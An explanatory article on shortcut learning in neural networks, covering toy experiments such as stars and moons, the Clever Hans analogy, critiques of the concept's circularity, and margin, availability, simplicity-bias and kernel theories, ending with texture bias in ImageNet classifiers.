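# Shortcut learning in neural networks as an explanation for failures to generalise

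## What a shortcut is and what the explanation claims

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model scores well on its test by following a rule that its designers did not intend and that stops working once conditions change. In the usual example, an image classifier does well at recognising cows by detecting grass, which appears in most photographs of cows, and then misses a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected such cases from across the field in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and argued that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. Their examples include a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals, a language model that relied on the word "not" to pick out the right argument, and a hiring tool that favoured men.

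The shortcut explanation is appealing because it accounts for many odd failures with one mechanism. It is also easy to claim without enough evidence, because in hindsight almost any failure on new data looks like the result of a shortcut.

### Training and testing a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the network receives an example, such as an image, and computes an output. A loss function measures how far that output is from the correct label, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. After many rounds, the network implements a *decision rule*, a mapping from inputs to outputs that nobody wrote by hand. Because the loss depends only on the output and the label, training doesn't check how the network reached its answer.

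Researchers normally split their data at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then come from the same distribution, so this is called an *i.i.d. test* ("independent and identically distributed"). It reveals when a network has merely memorised its training images, but not when the network has learned a rule that works for the wrong reason, if that rule holds throughout the data. Detecting such a rule requires an *o.o.d. test* ("out of distribution"), which uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as cows on beaches or scans from a hospital that supplied no training images.

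Some of the later cases concern language models. Most of these are Transformers, an architecture whose attention layers model how the words of a text relate to one another. Developers typically train a Transformer on a large body of general text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for one task. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer.

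### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate their idea with a toy experiment. Each image is 200 by 200 pixels and contains one shape, a star or a moon. They made 4,000 training images, half of each kind, and placed every star in the top right or bottom left quarter and every moon in the top left or bottom right. They used these images to train a plain network of three fully connected layers, in which every pixel has its own connections. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and also did well on new images with the same layout. They then tested it on 2,000 images in which the shape could appear anywhere, and its accuracy was 51.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

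The network had learned where the shape was. Nothing in the training images favours shape over location, though a person looking at them would say the task is obviously about shape. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account of the same work in The Gradient, explains that both are valid solutions under the training set-up, so there is no reason to expect a network to settle on shape.

They use the example to sort decision rules into four nested classes. The widest contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel, which every image does. The second contains the rules that fit the training data. Some of these are overfitting rules, which are correct on the training images but wrong on new images from the same source. The third contains the rules that also pass the i.i.d. test. For stars and moons there are at least three: judging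 by shape, judging by location, and counting the white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The innermost class contains the intended rule, which also works on o.o.d. tests.

A *shortcut* is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails when conditions change. The cue it relies on is the *shortcut feature*, here location. The *intended feature*, here shape, is the property the designers wanted the network to use. Many papers call it the "core" or "stable" feature. The table shows how each rule would perform.

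| Rule | Training images | New images, same layout | Shapes scattered | Same layout, sizes varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | half right | half right | half right | half right |
| Recall the exact training images | right | fails | fails | fails |
| Judge by location | right | right | half right | right |
| Count white pixels | right | right | right | fails |
| Judge by shape | right | right | right | right |

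In the same experiment, Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. This version averages the responses over all positions before it answers, so it has almost no access to location. It scored 100% on both the training images and the scattered ones. As the table shows, a rule that counts white pixels would also have scored 100%, because the test changed only the positions, so the result does not establish that the network learned shape. Passing an o.o.d. test rules out only the shortcuts that the test breaks.

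### Where shortcuts come from

On this account a shortcut requires two things. The first is an opportunity in the data, meaning an unintended feature that correlates with the label. Cows tend to appear on grass and sheep on hillsides, so a network may label a lush, empty landscape as a herd of grazing sheep. Collecting more data does not remove the opportunity if the new data carry the same bias. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as that between cows and pasture, from correlations introduced by data collection. Gathering a new dataset more carefully should remove only the second kind.

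Shortcuts also depend on how the learner combines features. Training for classification rewards any feature that is enough to tell the classes apart in the dataset, and doesn't reward a fuller description of what a cow is. A network can therefore rely on one or two cues and ignore the rest, for instance by using an object's texture but not its shape. In extreme cases the whole decision depends on a single pixel.

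A case from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, shows the two ingredients coming apart. They examined two classifiers for a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, in which about one fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag in the corner. Nobody had noticed. Both classifiers had excellent test scores. One, an older type of model that is not a neural network, relied mainly on the tag; the other, a fine-tuned deep network, relied on the horse and its rider. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the older model's verdict and left the network's almost unchanged. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". So the same opportunity produced a shortcut in one learner and none in the other. (The deep network had a weakness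 of its own: it identified some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding at the edge of the image.)

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) makes the same point with sound recordings, using datasets deliberately built to contain five different misleading correlations. The classifiers picked up four of them as shortcuts but not the fifth, although it was also available in the data.

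What a learner does with an opportunity depends on its *inductive bias*, its preferences among the rules that fit the data. Geirhos and colleagues trace these preferences to four sources:

- The architecture. Convolutions make location hard to use, which is why the convolutional network could not take the fully connected network's shortcut.
- The training data. Designers can sometimes block a particular shortcut by altering the examples.
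- The loss function. The standard loss for classification, cross-entropy, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.
- The optimiser. The usual methods lean towards simple functions, and their settings matter. Large learning rates favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small ones leave more room for complex patterns and for memorisation.

The last of these can directly affect how much a network relies on a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports experiments with coloured digits in which the images and architecture stayed the same, but the network relied less on colour when each update was computed from a smaller batch of examples, which makes the optimiser's steps noisier.

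Networks that rely on shortcuts still generalise a good deal, but in directions that people find strange. Geirhos and colleagues show an abstract pattern of curves that standard networks classify as a guitar with high certainty, although no such picture occurred in training. These networks classify an enormous set of images as guitars, and many of them look like noise to a human eye. Geirhos and colleagues describe the problem as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". The explanation therefore predicts what kind of errors a network will make. A network that follows a cue should keep following it where the cue misleads, and its wrong answers should be the ones the cue points to.

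### A horse, some rats and Morgan's Canon

Psychologists met this problem long before neural networks existed. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, describes testing the horse with cards that had numerals on them. Hans answered correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present knew it. With large blinders on, Hans was right 89% of the time if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not.

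The cue was a tiny movement. After posing the problem, the questioner would lean forward slightly, and Hans would begin to tap. At the right number, the questioner would unknowingly jerk their head up a little, and Hans would stop. Pfungst tested whether the movement caused the horse's response. He reports that Hans answered wrongly when questioners deliberately suppressed it, and that anyone who knew the signs could use them to make the horse respond at will.

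Geirhos and colleagues add a story about laboratory rats that used the smell of the paint to tell apart maze walls of different colours. The rats seemed to be seeing the colours, despite their poor colour vision, until the experimenters controlled for odour and the ability vanished. The evidence for this story is thin, consisting of a psychologist's recollection from the early 1990s, later confirmed by email. Their human example is better documented. Educational researchers use the term "surface learning" for rote study that serves a narrow test. It helps students on typical multiple-choice exams but fails them on essay questions, so a teacher who sees only the multiple-choice marks may rank a student who has memorised the material above one who understands it.

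In 1903 the comparative psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process where a lower one would do. Geirhos and colleagues adapt this as a "Morgan's Canon for machine learning": "Never attribute to high-level abilities" what shortcut learning can adequately explain. By this rule, a high score on an object recognition dataset is first of all evidence about performance on that dataset. It does not establish that the network recognises objects in a way that would carry over to other pictures until someone has ruled out the simpler rules that could produce the same score.

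The maxim has critics. Buckner, in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, argues that several standard criticisms of deep networks contain a comparative bias, including the charge that networks exploit loopholes and never learn real solutions. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, want to use methods from animal research to guard against both understating and overstating what AI systems can do. Their worry about understatement seems right, and the maxim allows for it by requiring that the simpler explanation account for the behaviour "adequately". In the case of Hans, the simpler explanation was adequate because Pfungst found the cue and could use it to control the horse's responses. A suspicion that some cue must exist is a reason to run experiments, but it is not yet an explanation.

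### The circularity objection

A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test and fails on new data. When a network passes its i.i.d. test and fails on new data, explaining the failure by saying that the network learned a shortcut therefore restates the observation. Every network with these results has a shortcut by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise.

Li and colleagues define shortcut features by comparing pairs of inputs. With coloured digits, for example, some pairs differ in colour but show the same class of digit, while others share a colour but differ in digit. Colour is a shortcut feature relative to digit if the model's mistakes on such pairs follow colour more than digit. They prove that whenever a perfect intended feature exists and a model's accuracy lies strictly between 0 and 100%, the model has some shortcut feature. They take this as a sign of how pervasive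 the risk is, but it could also mean that the definition is too broad. In a two-class task, the definition allows the model's own answer to count as a feature. If the model gets some members of a class right and others wrong, it is mistaken on every pair where its answers differ but the true labels agree, and on every pair where its answers agree but the true labels differ. Its answer therefore qualifies as a shortcut feature with the largest bias the definition permits, even though a model's answers cannot explain its errors.

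The phrase "new data" is also vague. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed 65 papers and found that researchers call a correlation spurious for four different reasons: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to generalise, a human would not use it, or it is harmful. Those who appeal to generalisation rarely specify which distributions a rule should generalise to. They cannot require all of them, because every correlation fails to hold in some distribution, and every rule a network could learn would then be a shortcut.

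One way to avoid this circularity is to define shortcuts without mentioning failure, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* does. Under its definition, a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on features that are not relevant to the task. Somebody still has to decide which features are relevant. The water behind a duck is irrelevant if the task is to sort birds by appearance, but relevant if it is to sort them by habitat. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge the need for this judgement when they write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

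*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a statistical definition. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but after deployment it no longer does. Shortcut learning means relying on the spurious part. This definition is precise and fits cases where the cue improves predictions on the training data, but it excludes the stars and moons example. Shape alone determines the label of every training image there, so location adds no information and, taken literally, the definition implies that the fully connected network learned no shortcut. Any account of shortcut learning also has to cover cases like this, where a network relies on a cue it does not need.

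### Three checks

Even with a better definition of a shortcut, showing that one caused a particular failure would require evidence. There are three claims to test: the cue was useful in the training data, the network relied on it, and this reliance caused the failure. Each claim could be false, and each needs a different experiment.

1. **The data check.** Someone identifies the cue without using the failure as evidence for it, and the cue predicts the labels in the training data.
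2. **The swap check.** Changing the cue, while leaving the intended feature alone, changes the network's output.
3. **The retraining check.** After researchers remove the cue's usefulness from the training data, the same kind of network, trained afresh, generalises as intended.

The data check is the easiest and provides the weakest evidence. Large datasets contain so many correlations that a thorough search will usually find one, and the audio experiment shows that classifiers can fail to use a cue even when it is usable.

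The most telling design for the swap check is a *cue conflict*, an input whose cues point to different answers, like the Ferrari with the horse picture's tag. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses this design to test robots that act on spoken or written instructions. In the training data, each task is paired with an irrelevant visual cue. At test time, the researchers give the robot the instruction for one task and show it the cue for another. The "shortcut rate" is the share of all such episodes in which the robot attempts the task paired with the cue in training. If the robot attempts the right task but drops the object, the failure does not raise the shortcut rate, so the measure distinguishes a shortcut from plain incompetence.

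Even a clear swap result does not show that the shortcut caused the failure, because a network may rely on a cue and still fail on new data for some other reason, such as blurred images. Testing the cause requires comparing networks that had the opportunity to learn the shortcut with networks that did not. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data, and measures the damage as lost accuracy on clean test images. If accuracy returns once the cue is useless in training, that is strong evidence that the shortcut caused the failure. If it does not return, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may have learned another shortcut, or the intended feature may be too hard for it to learn from the available data.

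The toy network passes the data check because the researchers planted the cue. On the swap check, the evidence is good but incomplete. Accuracy fell to 51.0% when the shapes were moved but not altered, so location mattered. But a network that used only location would be right about half the time on scattered shapes, because about half of them would land in their usual quarters by chance, and a network that was guessing would also be right about half the time. Putting stars only where moons used to be, and moons only where stars used to be, would distinguish the two explanations, because a network that used only location should then score close to zero.

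Geirhos and colleagues do not report retraining the fully connected network on scattered shapes. Their success with a convolutional network comes close to this check, but they changed the architecture there and kept the same training data. Retraining might well have fixed the fully connected network. It might also have produced a mediocre classifier, because a network with separate connections for every pixel has to learn what a star looks like in each position, and 4,000 images may not be enough for that. Location would then explain only part of the failure, and the architecture would have to explain the rest.

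## A model that prefers the shortcut although a perfect feature is available

The network in the stars and moons experiment relied on location although shape alone would have been enough. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built a similar task that is small enough to work through with arithmetic. Many real tasks also have a feature that is enough on its own. For example, hair colour in a photograph of a face determines whether the person is blond, whatever else the picture contains.

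### A task with the answer in the input

Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is a list of 300 numbers, [B·z, y, noise]. The second number is the perfect feature: it equals the label, so a model that copied it would never be wrong. The first number is the shortcut. Its sign, z, agrees with y 90% of the time in training, and the factor B = 10 makes its magnitude ten times that of the perfect feature. The other 298 numbers are random noise. In the test data, z agrees with y only 10% of the time, and everything else stays the same.

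The model is linear, so it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. Puli and colleagues trained it on 1,000 samples with the usual log-loss (cross-entropy for two classes). It reached 100% accuracy on the training data with a loss of around one billionth, so the optimiser had not got stuck. On the test data its accuracy stayed below 40%, which is worse than guessing.

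To see what the model had learned, they split the test samples into those where the shortcut agrees with the label and those where it doesn't. Accuracy was about 90% on the first group and 30% on the second. The second group makes up 90% of the test data, so overall accuracy should be 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.36, which matches the measured result.

A model that ignored the shortcut would do equally well on both groups, and one that used only the shortcut would score 100% and 0%. This model falls between the two. Because the noise follows a normal distribution, we can also use the two accuracies to estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the output. The shortcut counts for about 2.4 times as much as the perfect feature, and the noise typically counts for slightly more than the shortcut. The model used the noise to memorise the exceptions in the training data, which is why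 it got all of those right but most of the exceptions in the test data wrong.

### Why the shortcut can be cheaper

A sample's *margin* is the model's output multiplied by the correct label. It is positive when the answer is right, and larger when the model is more confident in that answer. Log-loss falls as margins grow but never reaches zero, so even after the model gets every sample right, training can keep reducing the loss by enlarging the weights. If a linear model can separate the two classes, the direction of its weights gradually approaches that of the *maximum-margin* classifier. This classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights of all linear classifiers that give every training sample a margin of at least 1.

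A weight of 1 on the perfect feature gives every sample a margin of 1, with a penalty of 1. The shortcut is B = 10 times larger, so a weight of 1/10 on it gives a margin of 1 to every sample where z agrees with y, with a penalty of only 1/B², or 0.01. The other samples then have a margin of −1, and each must gain 2 to reach a margin of 1.

The model can use the noise to raise the margins of the exceptions, because each sample's random numbers identify it. With k exceptions and d noise dimensions, it can multiply each exception's noise by that exception's label, add up the results, and use a small multiple of the total as its noise weights. The dot product of an exception's noise with itself is about d, while its dot product with another sample's noise is much smaller because the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. A multiple of 2/d therefore raises each exception's margin by about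 2 and barely affects the other samples. These noise weights add about (2/d)² × k × d, or 4k/d, to the squared norm of the model's weights, which is about 0.13 for 10 exceptions in 300 dimensions.

| Rule | Margin where the shortcut agrees | Margin on 10 exceptions | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect feature alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut alone | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Shortcut plus memorised noise | about 1 | about 1 | about 0.14 |

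This is an approximation for small k. It ignores the products that fail to cancel, which matter more as the number of exceptions grows. In the experiment, about 100 of the 1,000 training samples were exceptions. For that number, the formula gives 1.33, which is higher than the value for the perfect feature.

Puli and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that the maximum-margin classifier will very probably depend more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if three conditions hold: fewer than a tenth of the samples are exceptions, the input has enough dimensions for the number of exceptions, and the shortcut is large enough. Such a classifier does no better than chance on new exceptions. The theorem can hold even when the model has fewer parameters than there are training samples, although many researchers had blamed shortcut learning on *overparameterisation* (having more parameters than samples).

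However, the constants in the proof are very loose. The proof requires more than five million times k·log(3n) dimensions, where n is the number of samples. Even a single exception among 1,000 samples would require tens of millions of dimensions, so neither the theorem nor the estimate above covers the run with 300 dimensions. Slow convergence may be part of the explanation for that run. The model picks up the shortcut first, because a larger input produces larger gradients, and then approaches the maximum-margin direction only slowly. The theorem shows that a preference for small weights can produce a shortcut, and the experiment shows that ordinary training does produce one, but the evidence that this preference caused the shortcut in the experiment is weaker than the paper suggests.

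### Asking for equal margins

Changing the loss function fixes the failure. The maximum-margin rule allows margins to differ between samples as long as none is below 1. Relying on the shortcut tends to make them differ, because the shortcut raises the margin where it agrees with the label and lowers it where it doesn't. Puli and colleagues therefore looked for losses that favour *uniform margins*, meaning the same margin on every sample.

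By their Theorem 2, any linear classifier with uniform margins uses only the perfect feature if there are fewer dimensions than samples. In the task above, uniform margins require 300 weights to satisfy 1,000 equations. Putting weight only on the perfect feature satisfies them all, whereas random noise cannot cancel the variation that the shortcut would add to the margins across so many samples. With more dimensions than samples, this guarantee disappears because many different weightings give uniform margins.

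They tested four losses of this kind, which they call margin control. Each falls until the margin reaches a certain size and then rises again. One adds a penalty on the square of the model's output to the ordinary log-loss. On the linear task, margin control reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes through the training data, while ordinary training was still below chance after 100,000. Margin control also reached 100% with a neural network of 200 hidden units, on which ordinary training had failed too.

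The more familiar remedy for memorisation, a penalty on the squared weights, worked much less well. In a version of the task with 800 dimensions, the best penalty brought test accuracy to only about 50%, and heavier penalties did worse than none. This fits the argument that the model favours a large feature because it can use it with smaller weights, since penalising weights increases that advantage.

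The gains on real data were smaller. The standard measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the model handles worst. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour, it rose from 72.8% with ordinary training to between 79.4% and 82.8% with margin control. On CivilComments, where mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for detecting toxic comments, it rose from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%. Accuracy also improved on the Waterbirds pictures. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the CelebA result for ordinary training has a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the gain there is uncertain. The evidence is stronger when no shortcut labels are available, even for choosing the training settings. In that case, CelebA accuracy rose from 57.5% to at least 70.3%.

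### Predictivity and availability

The factor B changes how easily a network can extract the shortcut, but not how informative the shortcut is. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish these two properties in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. A feature's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the correct label in the training data, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the linear task, the perfect feature has a predictivity of 100% and the shortcut 90%, but the shortcut is more available.

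Hermann and colleagues vary these properties independently by generating data from two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut feature and one for the intended feature. Each number follows a bell curve centred above zero for one class and below zero for the other. The further apart the centres are, the more predictive the feature is. They then multiply each number by an amplification factor, place it along its own random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and add the two together. The amplification changes a feature's availability but not its predictivity. Passing a feature through several layers of a random network also changes its availability, because a model then has to undo more steps to recover it.

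Some reliance on a less predictive feature can be justified if it adds information, so the study does not treat all reliance as a fault. It tests both the trained model and the statistically optimal classifier on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features, and measures how closely the answers of each follow each feature. The *shortcut bias* is the model's reliance on the shortcut feature minus the optimal classifier's. A score of zero means that the model uses the shortcut feature exactly as much as the data justify.

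When both features were 90% predictive, networks preferred the more available one. They preferred a sufficiently available feature even when it was less predictive. With a 90% predictive intended feature and an 85% predictive shortcut amplified 64 times as much, the bias towards the shortcut grew as layers were added. Linear models had little bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce a bias.

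The same pattern appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions and used the colour of each shape as one of the two features. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, to classify the pictures. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle increased with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the bias persisted even if the circle was less predictive. Size may therefore help explain why classifiers use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

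Hermann and colleagues support these experiments with a theoretical argument based on the *neural tangent kernel*. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and this one describes how a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so they can calculate the trained network's output. They then examine how much that output would change if one feature were rescaled slightly. The output of a linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplification. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and class separation.

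By this formula, a feature with 85% predictivity needs only about 24% more amplification to outweigh one with 90%. The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative. The derivation also assumes that each class is tightly clustered and approximates the kernel as quadratic.

### Why one linear model is biased and another is not

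Hermann and colleagues find that linear models are nearly unbiased, but the model that failed in Puli and colleagues' experiment was linear. Both results hold because the two tasks leave a linear model very different amounts of freedom.

In Hermann and colleagues' data, every input is a combination of two directions in a nominally 100-dimensional space, so there are no noise dimensions in which to memorise exceptions. The classes also overlap, so no rule gets every sample right. Training uses squared error, for which there is a single best way to weigh the two features. Making one feature ten times larger makes its best weight ten times smaller and leaves the predictions unchanged. In Puli and colleagues' data, the classes are separable and there are 298 noise dimensions, so many weightings fit the training data perfectly. The preference for small weights can then determine which weighting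 training selects, and the result depends on how large each feature is.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) isolate the role of this preference by studying linear regression in which only the intended feature determines the label, apart from random error, and the other feature is correlated with the intended one. To measure reliance on the second feature, they replace the intended feature with an unrelated one, like swapping a boat for a truck against the same blue background, and check whether the output still follows the original label. With enough data to determine a unique solution and no penalty on the weights, this reliance is zero on average, but adding a penalty introduces it. They also prove that the penalty with the lowest error on an i.i.d. test lies in a range where reliance still increases with the penalty. Tuning a model for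 its ordinary test score may therefore increase its reliance on the shortcut.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show the role of spare dimensions most clearly, in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. They use almost the same task as Puli and colleagues, with 1,000 training samples and a varying number of noise dimensions. As the dimensions increase, there is enough noise for ordinary training to fit the exceptions, and accuracy on the shifted test falls. Their remedy, *whitening*, transforms the data so that every direction varies equally, which removes the advantage of large features. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise dimensions than samples, and it still did much better than ordinary training when there were more. They show that whitening also pushes a maximum-margin classifier towards uniform margins, so the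 two remedies are closely related.

A linear model can therefore be biased towards available features, but only when more than one solution fits the training data. This is usually the case for deep networks, because they have more than enough parameters to memorise exceptions. Their nonlinearity adds another bias.

### Simple features and starved ones

Simplicity, like size, can make a feature easy to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) study *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as the feature allows. One piece is enough if positive examples lie on one side of a point and negative examples on the other, but six are needed if the two classes alternate in seven bands.

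In one experiment, researchers joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that every image showed either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Several standard networks reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the digits between images, the networks could no longer tell the classes apart, but shuffling the photographs did not change their accuracy. Yet a network trained only on the photographs scored 95.4%.

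A second experiment shows that this preference can lower accuracy even when conditions do not change. Shah and colleagues combined one simple feature that was 95% predictive with many seven-band features that were each 100% predictive. The networks scored about 95% on an i.i.d. test and fell to chance when the researchers randomised the simple feature. Randomising the complex features made no difference. An extensive search over training settings did not help, but when the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex features and scored 100%. This result passes the retraining check and shows that such networks could learn the complex features from the available data. With the simple feature present, training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above what that feature could provide, so the networks had probably memorised many of the exceptions,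 as the linear model did.

Simplicity in this sense cannot explain the linear task, where each feature needs only one straight boundary. Puli and colleagues point out that it also doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later in training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) offers one answer, which it calls *gradient starvation*. Under log-loss, an example's influence on the weights shrinks as the network becomes confident about it. An example with a margin of 5 has about one seventy-fifth of the influence of an example with a margin of 0. Once a network can classify most examples by the shortcut, those examples contribute little to learning anything else.

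In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first would reduce the trained network's response to the second. They prove that, in a simplified model of a wide network, this happens with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, is the penalty on the squared output that Puli and colleagues later included among their margin-control losses.

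One test of spectral decoupling used coloured digits. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training, depending on the batch of data, but only 10% of the time in testing. A network trained the ordinary way scored 23.7% on the test, and one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colours. On images with the colour but no digit, its predictions matched the colour as often as the ordinary network's did, but with less confidence, so the shape of a digit could outweigh the colour.

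These figures need some care because the researchers chose their settings using the test data. The task also lacks a perfect feature. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so in training the digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time and its colour about 85%. Colour predicted the training labels better, so starvation is not needed to explain why a model would rely on it.

The theory also fits the linear task poorly. Puli and colleagues note that it assumes training samples are nearly unrelated, so that multiplying any two number by number and adding up the products gives almost zero. In the linear task, two samples with the same label and the same shortcut value give 101 before counting the noise. Spectral decoupling still reached 100% on that task, so it must be able to work for another reason, plausibly uniform margins.

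### Shortcuts as dominant patterns in the kernel

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that maximum margins do not fully explain the preference for shortcuts either. They use the neural tangent kernel to break a network's output into patterns called eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue, and the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. They analyse a linear network trained on data that fall into clusters, most of which share a shortcut feature. The patterns associated with the biggest clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

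The model also keeps relying on the shortcut after training has converged if the samples within each cluster are spread out. Lim and colleagues derive a formula for the final weight of a cluster's pattern. Suppose one cluster has 45% of the data and another has 5%, and both are centred at distance 1 from the origin, in perpendicular directions. With an average variance of 0.1, the final weights are 0.82 and 0.33. With a variance of 0.001, they are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.98. Lim and colleagues therefore object to the assumption of tight clusters in Hermann and colleagues' theory, since real data are widely scattered.

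This analysis uses squared error, which does not lead to a maximum-margin classifier. Lim and colleagues also prove that as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, the resulting classifier approaches the squared-error classifier. A network can thus still favour the shortcut even when training controls its margins. Uniform margins succeed on the linear task because the perfect feature there fits every label with zero squared error, so both methods select it. When the clusters are scattered, no linear rule can give every sample the same margin, and the best compromise favours the larger clusters.

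Lim and colleagues extend the idea to photographs by defining availability as how closely a set of labels aligns with the kernel's dominant patterns. In a ResNet-18 pretrained on other images, the shortcut labels for Waterbirds and CelebA had higher availability than the correct labels. But the researchers had found these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on the test set, so the result does not pass the data check. A test with digits avoids this problem. The researchers added a patch to the corner of the image as a shortcut, and the measured availability increased as they enlarged the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

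The theory covers only linear networks and idealised clusters, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present. They also note that moving a cluster's centre further from the origin increases its eigenvalue but can reduce its weight in the final classifier. A large eigenvalue is therefore better evidence that a network will learn a feature early than that it will still depend on it at the end of training.

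## Texture and shape in image classifiers

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers planted the shortcut, so they knew what to look for. When a network has learned from ordinary photographs, researchers first have to find out which cue it uses. The best-known attempt concerns networks trained on *ImageNet*, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories that was for years the standard training set for image classifiers. In 2018, several of the researchers who later named shortcut learning reported that convolutional networks trained on it recognise objects mainly by texture, such as fur or skin, whereas people use shape. This became a standard example of a shortcut, but later experiments suggest that "texture" may be the wrong name for it.

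### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Researchers already had reason to suspect that networks relied on texture, because networks could still classify pictures with scrambled shapes but did badly on sketches, which keep an object's outline and lose its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten in each of 16 categories, and turned them into black silhouettes and line drawings. Four convolutional networks recognised far fewer of these than people did. However, a network trained on photographs may fail on a line drawing because none of its training images looked like one, so this result could not establish that the networks relied on texture.

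They therefore made cue-conflict images by *style transfer*, which combines the layout of one picture with the style of another. The method records where a trained network's filters respond in the first picture, which captures its layout, and how strongly different filters respond together in the second, regardless of location, which captures its style. It then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until that picture has both. One image has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled skin of an elephant. The researchers made 1,280 such images, using only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly. They excluded 80 from the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category.

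Ten people classified the images. Each image appeared for a fraction of a second, after which they clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture. The researchers converted the networks' answers to the same 16 categories and calculated a *shape bias* for each person and network:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Each image combined the outline of one category with the surface texture of another. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that matched the outline, out of all answers that matched either the outline or the texture. People had an average shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50's top answer for a cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant".

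### Changing the training images

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the architecture caused the texture bias by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture then gave no information about the category, while the overall shape mostly survived. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%. They concluded that the texture bias was "induced by ImageNet training data", and suggested that networks trained on the original pictures take a shortcut because textures are enough to classify them.

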